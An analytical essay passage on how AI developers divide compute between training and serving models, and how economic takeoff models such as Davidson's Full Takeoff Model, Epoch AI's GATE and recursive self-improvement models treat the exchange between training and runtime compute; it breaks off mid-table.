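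Developers train models further after the first training phase before releasing them, so it matters whether this result survives post-training. Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned all the models on example questions and answers for three of the tests, and the small overtrained models still did better. On SciQ, when the training counted only errors in the answers, an 84-million-parameter model scored 66.8%, against 57.6% for the best model under Chinchilla scaling. The best amount of overtraining fell somewhat, which fits earlier findings that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune. The experiments didn't include reinforcement learning for long reasoning, so they don't show whether the result holds for reasoning models.

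The laws also assume a perfect verifier, which users rarely have for knowledge questions. If the extra samples were less useful, the best model would be larger. The forecasts extend to 10²⁵ FLOP, more than five orders of magnitude beyond any model in the study. When Roberts and colleagues fitted the laws only to the 85 older models, the predictions for the new ones were too optimistic, with average errors of 2.8% for the version with added penalties and 8.4% for the one that predicts pass@k.

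Still, the direction of the result makes sense where answers are easy to check. For a code generator with a good test suite, a small model trained for a long time may be the best use of both the training and runtime budgets.

### How developers actually divide their compute

Companies publish few figures, and most of those figures combine training with research. Research and development (R&D) compute includes the final training run of each released model, as well as unreleased models, small experiments, failed runs and the generation of training data.

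Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and serving users in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. Epoch AI has used company filings and press reports to compile spending figures for three other developers.

| Developer and period | R&D compute | Compute for serving | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
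| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that had to publish their accounts when they went public. The Anthropic figures are less certain because they come from press reports, and Epoch AI inferred the cost of serving models from Anthropic's reported profit margin.

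Two crude estimates suggest that OpenAI split its 2025 compute spending roughly evenly between R&D and serving users. Jacobs, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, gives $19.18 billion for R&D, which includes salaries, and $7.5 billion for the cost of revenue, which consists largely of serving users. About $10.6 billion of the R&D spending went to Microsoft, and if all of that paid for compute, R&D took about 59% of the compute spending. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites press reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Subtracting the $7.5 billion cost of revenue leaves about 53% for R&D.

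That is good support for Erdil only if all R&D counts as training. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the share of R&D compute spending that went to final runs, the ones that produced released models. They converted each model's training FLOP into dollars, using typical chip speeds and rental prices, and divided the total by the company's R&D compute spending. The share was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the final runs' share of FLOP was probably higher.

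If OpenAI's final runs still took about 10% of R&D compute in 2025, they used only about 5% of its total compute, a tenth of what serving users took. That would be the best split only if the exchange rate were 0.1, and nobody has measured a rate that low except at the very end of the overtraining curve. It makes more sense to count at least some of the experiments as training, because a better training method found in an experiment benefits every copy of the model, just as more training compute does. But it also benefits later models and sometimes competitors, which the formula doesn't account for.

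The comparison also mixes up models of different ages, because most R&D compute in a given year goes into models that will serve users later, when the company is larger. Suppose a developer's compute triples every year and each model serves users in the year after its training. The developer would have to put 75% of each year's compute into R&D to use as much compute developing each model as serving it. If it split each year's compute evenly, each model would use three times as much compute in service as in development. The theory would therefore predict heavy R&D spending at fast-growing companies, though they might spend the same way just to keep up with rivals.

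OpenAI seems to expect training to keep the larger share of its compute spending. In February 2026, The Decoder reported a forecast that the company would spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030, with nearly $440 billion (66%) going to training. The split may have changed since. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that a July investor presentation raised the total compute forecast to $856 billion.

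Spending on R&D is also getting harder to separate from spending on running models, because researchers run existing models to help develop new ones. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month.

Growing demand from users has the opposite effect, favoring less compute per answer. In its May 2026 analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run a fixed model was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens that users wanted was growing about tenfold. With equal exponents, producing ten times as many answers takes only about 3.2 times as much training compute and 3.2 times as much total runtime compute, which is close to the growth in capacity. But the compute used per answer would have to fall by a factor of 3.2 every year. Unless better algorithms supplied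 part of that reduction, two years of it would require trading away a full OOM of runtime compute per answer, about as much as any single technique can save.

Chips are also improving faster at running agents than at arithmetic. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents (agentic inference capacity) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while their compute capacity, measured in 8-bit operations, had grown 2.6-fold. Memory probably explains much of the gap. Agents work with long contexts, so their speed depends heavily on how fast chips can fetch data, and the May analysis found that memory bandwidth was growing faster than FLOP/s. These figures measure potential capacity rather than actual use, since developers can use many of the same chips for training.

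A gap this large means FLOP counts increasingly understate how much agent work a given set of chips can do. In the middle of the exchange range, the gap wouldn't change the best way to split spending. If the same money buys 1.8 times as much running, output rises by a factor of 1.8^b for any split, so the best share for training is still a/(a + b).

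## The tradeoff setting in Davidson's compute-centric takeoff model

Developers can choose how to divide their compute between training and running models, and anyone who forecasts AI progress has to decide whether to model that choice. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model is an economic model of how quickly AI could go from doing a fifth of human cognitive work to doing all of it. He explains it in *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), the long version of his study for Open Philanthropy. In the main version of the model, no amount of runtime compute makes up for too little training. An optional setting lets developers use more runtime compute to make up for less training, and a reviewer of the report considered the results very sensitive to this setting.

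### Two requirements for every task

According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the model consists mainly of three equations, which calculate the output of goods and services, of research on chips, and of research on AI software. Each combines physical capital, human labour and effective compute. The results determine how much capital and compute the world has in the next time step, and how much of the work AI can take over. Better AI speeds up research on chips and software, which leads to better AI. Across many runs with different inputs, the median date for AI that could do all cognitive work is 2045, and the median takeoff lasts 3.6 years. The takeoff figure excludes runs in which such AI arrives after 2100.

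Every cognitive task in the model has two requirements. The *training requirement* is the effective compute needed to train an AI that can do the task. The *runtime requirement* is the FLOP/s that the AI needs to match one person's output on the task. Dividing the available FLOP/s by the runtime requirement gives the number of AI workers.

In Davidson's model, AI automates a task only when somebody has completed a large enough training run and there are enough chips to replace all the people who do the task. If people write a billion emails a day, for example, AI systems must be able to write more than a billion a day of similar quality. Davidson doesn't model delays from regulation or from companies that resist automation, so his model's dates are for when AI could take over the work, which may be earlier than when it does.

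### The default numbers

Davidson's median estimate is that training an AI to do all cognitive tasks would take 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He starts from Ajeya Cotra's report, which used comparisons with brains and trends in machine learning to estimate the compute needed for AI that transforms the economy. Her best guess was 10³⁵ FLOP, which Davidson raises tenfold because doing every task is harder. The largest training run he knew of in July 2022 used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Better algorithms would close part of the gap, since the model counts effective compute.

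Davidson estimates that training AI to do all tasks takes about 4 OOM more compute than training it to do 20% of them, which puts the training requirement for 20% at around 10³² FLOP. This estimate is a judgement based on conflicting evidence. Extrapolated test scores of GPT models suggest a gap of about 5 OOM, while the relationship between brain size and IQ in humans suggests 2 to 3. Practical difficulties also suggest a smaller gap, because companies may not rearrange their work until AI can do nearly all of a job. Davidson wouldn't be surprised by a gap of 1 OOM or 8.

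An unnamed reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* thinks 4 OOM may be too small. Progress within one domain, such as from amateur to champion in Go, is weak evidence of the distance between the easiest valuable task for AI and the hardest. Several of the other comparisons give only a lower limit. The reviewer would use the largest of these limits, whereas Davidson seems to average them.

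Running the system takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the hardest tasks and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the first 20% of tasks. The runtime requirements are closer together than the training requirements partly because a model that takes ten times more compute to run typically takes a hundred times more to train. Training on longer tasks also raises training compute without changing runtime compute.

An AI worker can do more in a day than a person. Davidson counts a factor of 3 for working without sleep or leisure and a factor of 2 for better motivation. Dividing 10¹⁷ by 6 gives about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to replace one person in the production of goods and services. For research he includes another factor of 10 for faster thinking, which lowers the requirement to about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

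### Why the main version leaves runtime compute unused

With these defaults, the training requirement nearly always limits automation, and the runtime requirement hardly matters. Davidson shows why with a smaller example, in which a system takes 10³² FLOP to train over four months, or about 10⁷ seconds. This requires a cluster that does 10²⁵ FLOP per second. A tenth of that cluster can later run 100 million copies of the system at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s each.

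At the default of 10³⁶ FLOP, the whole cluster could do the work of about 6 trillion people once the training run finishes, which is many times the world's workforce. One day earlier, the same chips can't do the hardest task at all, because the model has no option to make up for less training by running a weaker system for longer.

This is far more than the roughly 15,000 copies that a cluster could run after training a language model on 1.4 trillion tokens in 90 days. Davidson's figure is larger because his training requirement allows for long-horizon tasks, where a model might have to work for months before it gets one piece of feedback. Such training would take enormous amounts of compute without increasing the compute needed to run the finished model. If horizons matter less, the training requirement would be lower, leaving less spare runtime compute to trade.

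### What the setting changes

With the setting on, more runtime compute than a task requires can compensate for too little training compute. Such a rule needs an exchange rate and a maximum. Let T be a task's training requirement, R its runtime requirement, and x the number of OOM by which developers fall short of T. The task then needs

training compute of T / 10ˣ and a running rate of R × 10ᵉˣ, with x between 0 and m

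where e is the exchange rate and m is the most OOM of training that developers can save. Turning the setting off has the same effect as setting m to zero.

These formulas are a reconstruction from Davidson's description. The exact definitions in the model's code are unconfirmed, as are the rate and maximum he considered realistic. The examples below use a rate of 1.4.

Saving 1 OOM of training at this rate multiplies the compute for running an AI worker by about 25, from 1.7 × 10¹⁶ to 4.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Davidson notes that people could rent a chip that does about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for $1 an hour. At that price, the cost of running an AI worker rises from about $170 to $4,200 an hour. With the 15-fold increase that Jones measured in Hex, it would rise to $2,500. With the extra factor of 10 for an AI researcher, the cost would rise from $17 to $420 an hour at a rate of 1.4.

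The table continues the example and shows how many AI workers the training cluster could run after four months of training. The last column uses a much lower training requirement, 10³⁰ FLOP, with the same runtime requirement.

| Training saved (OOM) | Compute per AI worker (FLOP/s) | Hourly price at $1 per 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | AI workers, if full training takes 10³⁶ FLOP | AI workers, if full training takes 10³⁰ FLOP |
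|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ | $170 | 6 trillion | 6 million |
| 1 | 4.2 × 10¹⁷ | $4,200 | 24 billion | 24,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ | $105,000 | 95 million | 95 |
| 3 | 2.6 × 10²⁰ | $2.6 million | 380,000 | 0 |

Each order of magnitude of training compute saved cuts the number of AI workers by a factor of about 250, because the cluster is ten times smaller and each worker needs 25 times as much compute to run.

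If the extra compute all goes into a longer chain of thought on the same chips, each AI worker is also 25 times slower, so it takes 25 of them to keep up with one person. Running them in parallel doesn't help when each step has to wait for the previous one. The reviewer suspects that artificial networks can use the tradeoff better than brains, because they process each step faster.

### Early, scarce and expensive at first

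The dollar prices in the table can't be forecasts, because nobody could afford the training run at the same price for compute. At $1 an hour for 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a run of 10³⁵ FLOP would cost about $280 quadrillion, thousands of times the world's annual output. Chips and algorithms would have to improve enormously before anyone could train the system, and those improvements would also make it cheaper to run.

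Comparing an hour of an AI worker's labor with the training run gives a better estimate of the price. After a saving of 1 OOM in training compute, the hour takes 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP and training takes 10³⁵. If the training run costs $1 trillion, the hour costs about 1.5 cents. So with Davidson's default training requirement, a system that saves 1 OOM of training would be cheap and plentiful from the start.

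With a larger saving of 3 orders of magnitude in training compute, training takes 10³³ FLOP and an hour of AI work takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. If the training run again costs $1 trillion, each hour of work costs about $950. The cluster could run 380,000 AI workers, which is a lot for one company but very few for the world economy.

The price would then fall quickly, because chips and algorithms keep improving and because each larger training run reduces the extra runtime compute the system needs. In one of Davidson's illustrations, spending on the largest training run grows by 30% a year, while the compute a dollar buys and the efficiency of algorithms each grow by 40%. These are continuous growth rates, so together they triple effective training compute each year. An AI worker that costs $950 an hour at first would cost about $90 after one year and $9 after two. The cluster's capacity would grow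 from 380,000 AI workers to about 5 million after one year, 75 million after two and a billion after three.

If the training requirement is low, even a small saving in training compute would leave AI workers scarce. If full training takes 10³⁰ FLOP, a system trained with 1 OOM less compute could do the work of only 24,000 people when run on its own training cluster. If that training run costs $10 billion, each hour of work costs about $150.

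Davidson usually dates AI capability without considering cost, because he expects AI to be cheaper than people as soon as it can do their tasks. He notes in a footnote that if the first AI to do a valuable task is very expensive to run, it makes more sense to track when automation becomes profitable. Using more runtime compute to make up for less training compute creates this situation. The first capable system could then arrive several years before AI has any large effect on employment or output.

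### Earlier arrival and a somewhat shorter takeoff

The reviewer says the results are very sensitive to the tradeoff setting but gives no figures, and any simulated dates with the tradeoff enabled are unconfirmed. A rough calculation from the model's requirements can still separate the setting's effect on arrival dates from its effect on takeoff length.

The next table uses Davidson's default exchange rate of 1.4 and default maximum of 3 OOM, with the growth rates from his illustration. In this example, automating a set of tasks takes a billion AI workers, all running on the training cluster. The middle columns give the size of the training run at which each event happens.

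| Event | Exchange off (FLOP) | Exchange on (FLOP) | Change in date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could automate 20% of tasks | 10³² | 1.8 × 10³¹ | 1.6 years earlier |
| First AI able to do every task | 10³⁶ | 10³³ | 6.3 years earlier |
| AI could automate all tasks | 10³⁶ | 2.7 × 10³⁴ | 3.3 years earlier |

The first capable system arrives much earlier than full automation because a few copies are enough for it to count as capable, so developers can use the maximum reduction in training compute. Automating all tasks takes a billion copies, and there is enough compute to run that many only when the reduction is down to about 1.6 orders of magnitude. With the tradeoff turned off, both events happen on the same day.

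Takeoff, the time from automating 20% of tasks to automating all of them, shortens by about a fifth, from 8.4 to 6.6 years. The end moves further than the start because the world has more chips by then, and so more runtime compute to trade for training compute. If runtime compute were so abundant that every task reached the maximum saving, the start and end would both move by 3 OOM, and the tradeoff would not change the length of takeoff if growth rates were constant.

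The calculation leaves out the feedback from AI to research, which matters a lot in the full model. In Davidson's medium scenario, takeoff lasts 5.0 years with AI's contribution to research and production, and 14.0 years without it. Turning on the tradeoff would strengthen this feedback, because research needs far fewer AI workers than the whole economy does. Davidson notes that AI could then automate all software research "much earlier".

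In the example with a 3 OOM saving, the first capable system, running on its training cluster, could do as much research as 3.8 million people. Davidson guesses that about 20,000 high-quality researchers were working on AI software when he wrote. AI could therefore take over software research while most other work still had to wait for more chips. If that speeds up progress, the rest of takeoff would be shorter than the 6.6-year estimate. But a shortage of compute for experiments, which more researchers wouldn't fix, could limit the speedup.

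The change in arrival dates is also approximate. It is larger if effective training compute is expected to grow more slowly, because each OOM then takes longer to cover. In Cotra's projections, effective training compute initially grows by about 0.36 OOM a year. At that pace, saving 3 OOM brings the first capable system forward by about eight years.

### How many orders of magnitude to allow

The reviewer rated the missing tradeoff as one of three high-severity problems. The reviewer argued that the results were sensitive to it and that there was a very strong case that developers would actually make it, and recommended turning it on "with reasonable settings". Reasoning models have since supported that prediction, because their developers sell settings that use more runtime compute to give better answers. Their success is weaker evidence of how many orders of magnitude of training compute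 a forecast should let developers save.

Davidson saw a conflict between the empirical evidence and the theoretical argument about how far training compute and runtime compute can be exchanged. In a passage the reviewer quotes, he wrote that the evidence typically supported an exchange over at least a few orders of magnitude (OOM), "but no more without additional tricks". The theoretical argument seemed to support an exchange almost without limit. The reviewer disagreed that the two conflicted and had built a theoretical model in which the exchange stops at about 3 OOM.

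A limit of 3 OOM is at the top of the 2 to 3 OOM range Villalobos and Atkinson estimated for combined techniques. They expected a wider range only for tasks with easily checked solutions, while Davidson's model covers all cognitive work, including management and medical advice. A single maximum for every task is therefore probably too high for some tasks and too low for others. Tasks that depend on facts the AI never learned would need a maximum near zero.

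The maximum matters more when the training requirement is higher. At a rate of 1.4 and a requirement of 10³⁰ FLOP, the training cluster can't run even one AI worker at human speed once the saving exceeds 2.8 OOM, so a maximum of 3 OOM makes no practical difference. At 10³⁶ FLOP, the cluster could run one AI worker after a saving of up to 5.3 OOM. Removing the maximum would therefore save another 2.3 OOM of training compute and bring the first capable system forward by nearly five years at the growth rates above.

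A limit of 3 orders of magnitude (OOM) on the tradeoff would not change the date at which AI could automate all tasks, because running a billion AI workers leaves enough compute to save only 1.6 OOM of training compute. For forecasts of the whole economy, whether the model allows the tradeoff at all therefore matters more than whether its maximum is 3 OOM or higher. The limit would delay the automation of software research by about two years, because replacing 20,000 researchers leaves enough compute to save almost 4 OOM.

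This is a reason to adopt another of the reviewer's suggestions. Davidson's sensitivity analysis changed one input at a time and kept the others at their defaults. The reviewer asked for each input's average effect over many values of the others, and for the effects of changing inputs in pairs. The exchange setting and the training requirement are a good pair to change together, because a high training requirement creates the spare runtime compute that gives the setting its large effect.

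The reviewer expected a faster and earlier takeoff than the model predicts, for reasons that go beyond this setting. Writing before reasoning models appeared, the reviewer said that a new way of using chains of thought might quickly bring AI to full capability, and that measures of algorithmic efficiency can't capture this. But if the model did apply, the reviewer thought takeoff might be slower than Davidson estimated, because the gap between the easiest and hardest tasks might exceed 4 OOM. Enabling the tradeoff brings arrival forward in both cases, but it doesn't determine the size of that gap.

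### The exchange in AI that improves its own software

Davidson does use the tradeoff in another part of his report, where he asks whether AI systems could improve their own software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. He takes the tradeoff from Jones's results in Hex and rounds the rate to 1 to 1, so doubling training compute halves the runtime compute needed for the same result.

Suppose AI systems have 1,000 units of compute in each round, with 500 for training their successors and 500 for running them as researchers. One round of research makes both training and running twice as efficient. The systems can respond in two ways:

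- They can train successors of the same quality for 250 units and use the other 750 to run them. The successors run twice as efficiently, so they do three times as much research as in the round before.
- They can keep using 500 units for training and get better successors, which need half as much runtime compute for the same result. The remaining 500 units then do four times as much research.

When training compute can be traded for runtime compute, the efficiency gains in training and running multiply, so self-improvement can speed up even if each kind of gain would be too weak alone. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. If only running gets more efficient, progress speeds up when r for running is above 1. With the tradeoff, progress speeds up when the r values for running and training sum to more than 1.

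Davidson's estimates from image recognition are 2.9 for running and 3.2 for training. He lowers them to about 1.1 and 1.2, because research effort may have grown faster than his data show, some of the gains may have been one-offs, and returns should shrink as software approaches its limits. He gives a 50% chance that efficiency gains alone would make progress speed up. He raises this to 85% to allow for more capable successors, citing the exchange as one of several arguments, then lowers it to 65% because of bottlenecks such as the compute needed for experiments.

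This argument requires the tradeoff to hold over a much narrower range than does a forecast in which runtime compute replaces several orders of magnitude of training compute. Training and running the systems each get half of the compute in every round, so the systems never move far along the equal-capability curve. But the argument depends on the 1-to-1 rate continuing to hold as training and running both become more efficient. Davidson's evidence for the rate comes from a board game, which he calls a toy environment, where the gains from training and search both run out near perfect play.

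## How later takeoff models treat deployed compute

Davidson's tradeoff setting switches his model between two ways of treating deployed compute, the runtime compute that trained AI models use to do work. Later takeoff models use both, and some use a third, in which training and runtime compute can replace each other without limit.

### One task under three rules

With a *fixed threshold*, as in the main version of Davidson's model, AI can't do a task until some developer completes a large enough training run. After that, more runtime compute only adds AI workers. With a *limited exchange*, as in Davidson's model when the setting that allows this is on, more runtime compute per worker lowers the training threshold by up to a set maximum. With *full multiplication*, an AI system's capability depends on training compute times runtime compute, so enough of one can make up for any shortage of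 the other.

Suppose 10,000 people do a task that requires 10³⁰ FLOP of training compute. The largest training run has used 10²⁷ FLOP, and the chips for running models could support 100,000 AI workers using the ordinary amount of compute. Training compute and runtime compute both grow by half an order of magnitude a year. Where the model allows runtime compute to substitute for training compute, the rate is 1 to 1. In the limited case, each worker can use at most ten times the ordinary compute.

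| Modelling choice | Years until AI can automate the task | AI workers the chips could then run on it | Years, if there were 100 times more runtime compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 6 | 100 million | 6 |
| Limited exchange | 4 | 1 million | 4 |
| Full multiplication | 2 | 10,000 | 0 |

Under full multiplication, training reaches 10²⁸ FLOP after two years, so each AI worker needs 100 times the ordinary compute. By then the chips could support a million ordinary workers, which is just enough for 10,000 workers that need 100 times as much compute. A hundred AI workers could do the task today.

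The last column matters for a company that buys far more chips to run its models. Under full multiplication, the purchase brings automation forward by two years. Under the other two rules, the date doesn't change, because training compute is the bottleneck for the task.

When chips are scarce, the limited exchange gives the same result as full multiplication, because there isn't enough runtime compute to reach the tenfold maximum. If the chips could support only 100 ordinary workers today, both rules would put automation five years away, compared with six under a fixed threshold.

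### How GATE turns investment into automated tasks

*GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the world economy from Epoch AI, uses a limited exchange. It works as a loop:

1. Investment buys chips. A dollar initially buys 10¹⁸ FLOP a year, rapid expansion costs disproportionately more, and about 30% of the stock is lost each year.
2. Spending on research improves chips and algorithms. Better algorithms raise the effective compute of every existing chip, while better hardware helps only new purchases.
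3. An imaginary planner divides the effective compute between training and running models. The planner also decides how much of the world's output to consume and how much to invest, aiming for the highest discounted value of people's consumption over time.
4. The size of the largest training run, together with the extra runtime compute that the model allows, determines which tasks AI can do. AI workers on those tasks raise output, and part of the output returns to step 1.

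The planner has no fixed rule for step 3. More training lets AI do new tasks and reduces the compute needed for hard tasks, while more runtime compute adds workers to tasks that AI can already do.

Let C_T be the effective compute in the largest training run and ι the factor by which a worker's runtime compute can exceed the ordinary amount. The capability of the best system, expressed as an equivalent amount of training compute, is

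C = C_T × ι^(1/m)

where m is the exchange rate. By default m is 2 and ι can be at most 100,000, so runtime compute can replace up to 2.5 OOM of training compute, or a factor of about 316.

GATE starts with 10% of tasks automated and assumes that automating all of them takes 10^36.5 effective FLOP. Its default settings imply that the share starts to rise at about 10^30.6 effective FLOP and then grows in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. In that range, substituting runtime compute for training compute adds about 38 percentage points to the share of tasks that AI can do with a given training run.

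AI can do a task with less training compute than the task requires, up to a limit, but each AI worker then needs more runtime compute. If a task requires 10³² FLOP and the largest training run used 10³¹, the shortfall is a factor of 10, and each worker needs 10², or 100, times the ordinary runtime compute. The multiplier reaches 100,000 at a shortfall of 2.5 orders of magnitude, beyond which AI can't do the task.

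The hardest tasks take 10²⁴ effective FLOP per worker per year after a full-sized training run, and 10²⁹ at the maximum multiplier. If the economy can use 10³⁴ effective FLOP a year on these tasks, that supports 10 billion workers after a full-sized training run but only 100,000 at the maximum multiplier. AI therefore becomes able to do the hardest tasks long before there is enough compute for it to do much of that work.

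Extra workers on tasks that AI can already do also have limited value, because GATE treats tasks as complements. If labour starts out spread evenly over all tasks and capital is held fixed, unlimited AI workers on a third of the tasks would raise output by only 50% under the default settings. If the displaced people moved to the remaining tasks, output would nearly double. Enabling AI to do a new task can raise output more than adding millions of workers to a task it can already do.

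GATE takes its limits from Villalobos and Atkinson. The maximum multiplier combines 4 OOM of extra runtime compute with 1 OOM from undoing overtraining. GATE lets runtime compute replace 2.5 OOM of training compute, which is within the 2 to 3 OOM that Villalobos and Atkinson expect from combined techniques, but it applies this figure to every task, including those that depend on facts the model lacks. The GATE paper gives ranges of 1 to 4 for m and 10³ to 10⁷ for the maximum multiplier. At the extremes of these ranges, runtime compute replaces from 0.75 to 7 OOM of training compute. Only tasks with easily checked answers might come near the upper end.

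### Does inference compute make any difference in GATE?

Ryan Greenblatt spent about three hours reviewing the paper, and his notes appear as Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*. He couldn't tell how important many of the model's parts were, and gave inference compute as an example: "does including it in the model make any difference?"

Deployed compute clearly matters as a supply of AI workers, since automated tasks would produce nothing without it. The effect of trading it against training compute is harder to determine, but the equations give a rough estimate of what AI could do at any scale. Suppose the effective compute of the largest training run grows by half an order of magnitude a year, in line with the paper's current trend of 5 orders of magnitude per decade.

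| Event | Without the exchange | With the default exchange |
|---|---|---|
| AI starts to automate new tasks | After 9.7 years | After 4.7 years |
| AI can do every task | After 21.6 years | After 16.6 years |

Both events come five years earlier, and the time between them stays the same. The effect on output would be smaller at first, because AI workers at the maximum multiplier take so much compute to run. It could also grow, because earlier automation would finance more chips, and the planner would choose a different split between training and running models. Measuring these effects would take two simulations that differ only in whether training and runtime compute can be exchanged, but even the weakest settings in the paper's ranges allow some exchange.

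Epoch AI warns in its documentation that GATE's numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns it produces. The program sometimes fails to find the planner's best plan, so Epoch suggests changing the settings slightly to see whether a surprising result persists. A small difference between two runs would therefore be weak evidence about inference compute.

In another review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub asked for a clearer justification of the tradeoff between training and runtime compute. Larger models usually use more compute per token, so he wondered why more training should reduce the runtime compute for a task. He suggested that a larger model might solve problems more directly and need fewer tokens.

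That explanation works for hard tasks but doesn't cover easy ones. In GATE, the ordinary runtime compute for a task never rises as models grow, even though the newest model does all automated tasks. In practice, a larger model uses more compute per token, so companies can save compute by keeping smaller models for the tasks they can already do. According to the paper, GATE's simplification should make very little difference.

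Greenblatt's larger objection was that GATE relates progress in chips and algorithms to research spending, without tracking whether people or AI systems do the research. Deployed compute can speed up research only by raising output, which makes more money available. He thought this effectively ignored AI systems that research faster or better than people, and considered it a fatal flaw. He also noted that GATE has no separate category for compute used in experiments.

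### Deployed compute as research labour

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, centres its forecasts on AI research. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI could fully automate coding and when it could far surpass the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

The model extends the trend in time horizons to estimate how much effective compute it would take to fully automate coding. With less effective compute, AI can do only a share of coding tasks. The model's developers set that share partly to match their estimate of how much AI speeds up coding today. Deployed compute supplies labour for the tasks AI can do. Adding more produces more code but doesn't make new tasks possible, so each task has a fixed threshold of effective compute, which differs between tasks.

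The data may still reflect some of the trade-off between training and runtime compute. Time horizons are measured by testing agents that use runtime compute, and newer agents often use more of it. The trend therefore counts gains from longer reasoning as gains from effective compute. This may be reasonable if runtime compute per task keeps rising at the usual pace, but the trend can't be used to calculate what a company could achieve by suddenly using 100 times more per task.

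The model also assumes a split of companies' compute between AI workers and experiments instead of finding the best one. The best split is hard to define because real companies don't work to a single deadline. A company that cared only about its most capable model at the end of the year would use all its compute for experiments, then switch entirely to training on some chosen date.

The new model predicts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did. A significant reason is that it predicts AI will speed up research less before then. If runtime compute could make harder coding tasks possible at high cost, some of that speedup might come earlier.

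Researchers use models of a *software intelligence explosion* to study whether AI could improve AI algorithms ever faster without more chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) review this work in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and add their own model. They describe how Eth and Davidson (2025) and Whitfill and Wu (2025) each tried to model the way human researchers, AI capabilities and compute for experiments combine to produce better algorithms. In such models, deployed compute supplies research labour, and its value depends on what else the research needs.

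For example, suppose research effort is 2/(1/L + 1/E), where L is labour, E is compute for experiments, and both start at 1. Ten times more labour raises research effort from 1 to only about 1.8, and unlimited labour can't raise it above 2. If labour could fully replace experiments, there would be no ceiling. Whitfill and Wu tried to use changes in the relative prices of labour and compute to estimate how easily one can replace the other, but their results were inconclusive.

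Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) also model the wider economy. More capable AI raises output, which pays for more chips, and these chips can train models, run experiments or run AI researchers. Deployed compute therefore speeds up research both directly and by earning money to buy more of every input.

### How many copies a better model is worth

Cunningham and colleagues count the effective number of AI researchers as

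N = K × C^γ

where K is the runtime compute for research, C measures the capability of the model, and γ is how strongly capability counts relative to the number of copies. Doubling K doubles N, so a unit of deployed compute adds researchers, and a better model makes each unit worth more.

They define C as the exponential of a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests. They derive a γ of about 0.15 to 0.3 from Villalobos and Atkinson, and estimate that C grows as effective training compute to the power 6.5, so N grows as K times effective training compute to the power 1 to 2. One more OOM of training makes each copy worth about 9 to 90 copies of the older model, which is an exchange rate of 1 to 2.

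The formula is a form of full multiplication because it sets no limit on the exchange. The estimates behind γ concern runtime compute that improves a single answer, but the formula uses them to convert better answers into a larger number of researchers, N. These two uses of runtime compute can have different effects, because if a model can't carry out one step of a research project, a thousand copies may all fail at that step.

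Their main result depends much less on the missing limit, because it uses only the local slope. AI progress sustains its own acceleration, in their model, if

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1.

They set the return to research at about 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The last factor is 6.5, so the middle factor has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. One more ECI point, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, must therefore raise research effort by about 15%.

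If companies choose their research inputs to minimise costs, the middle factor equals γ times the share of research spending that goes on runtime compute. With γ at 0.3, that share would have to exceed about half for the product to exceed 1. With γ at 0.15, the product would be just under 1 even if all research spending went on runtime compute. Cunningham and colleagues know of no public data on the share, although OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

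Cunningham and colleagues also make a more direct estimate, using reports from Anthropic's staff that a 2026 model made them about four times as productive. They think that figure is probably too high, but even a fourfold increase, spread over the 16 ECI points gained since February 2025, is only about 9% per point. That is below the threshold, though they expect the effect of each point to keep growing. Self-reported productivity at individual tasks is also a weak measure of how fast a whole research programme moves.

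Limits on trading training compute against runtime compute would matter if someone used N to predict research many years ahead. Cunningham and colleagues allow for such limits in general by noting that the responses in their condition can change over time. In one case they consider, better algorithms help only when training runs are large enough to use them. More AI researchers would then keep finding better algorithms, but capability would stop improving until training compute caught up.

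### Cheap models and unlimited exchange

The most explicit use of full multiplication is in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. Gundlach and colleagues argue there that developers with small, fixed budgets will gradually catch up with the largest companies. They use a version of the Chinchilla formula in which loss is

L = 1.7 + 1,070 × C^(−0.155)

where C is effective training compute. Cheaper hardware and better algorithms give the small developer about 3.9 times more effective compute each year. The largest companies also increase their spending about 3.6-fold a year. The gap in loss first widens, but each further OOM reduces loss by less, so after about 3.3 years the gap starts to narrow.

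They extend this argument to runtime compute, reasoning that if it multiplies training compute, it runs into the same diminishing returns and the conclusion holds. One can test this roughly by treating C in the formula as training compute times extra runtime compute. In their example, $1,000 buys a small developer about 10²⁰ FLOP. The table compares the resulting model with one trained on 10²⁶ FLOP that uses no extra runtime compute.

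| Extra runtime compute for the small model | Equivalent training compute (FLOP) | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁰ | 0.75 |
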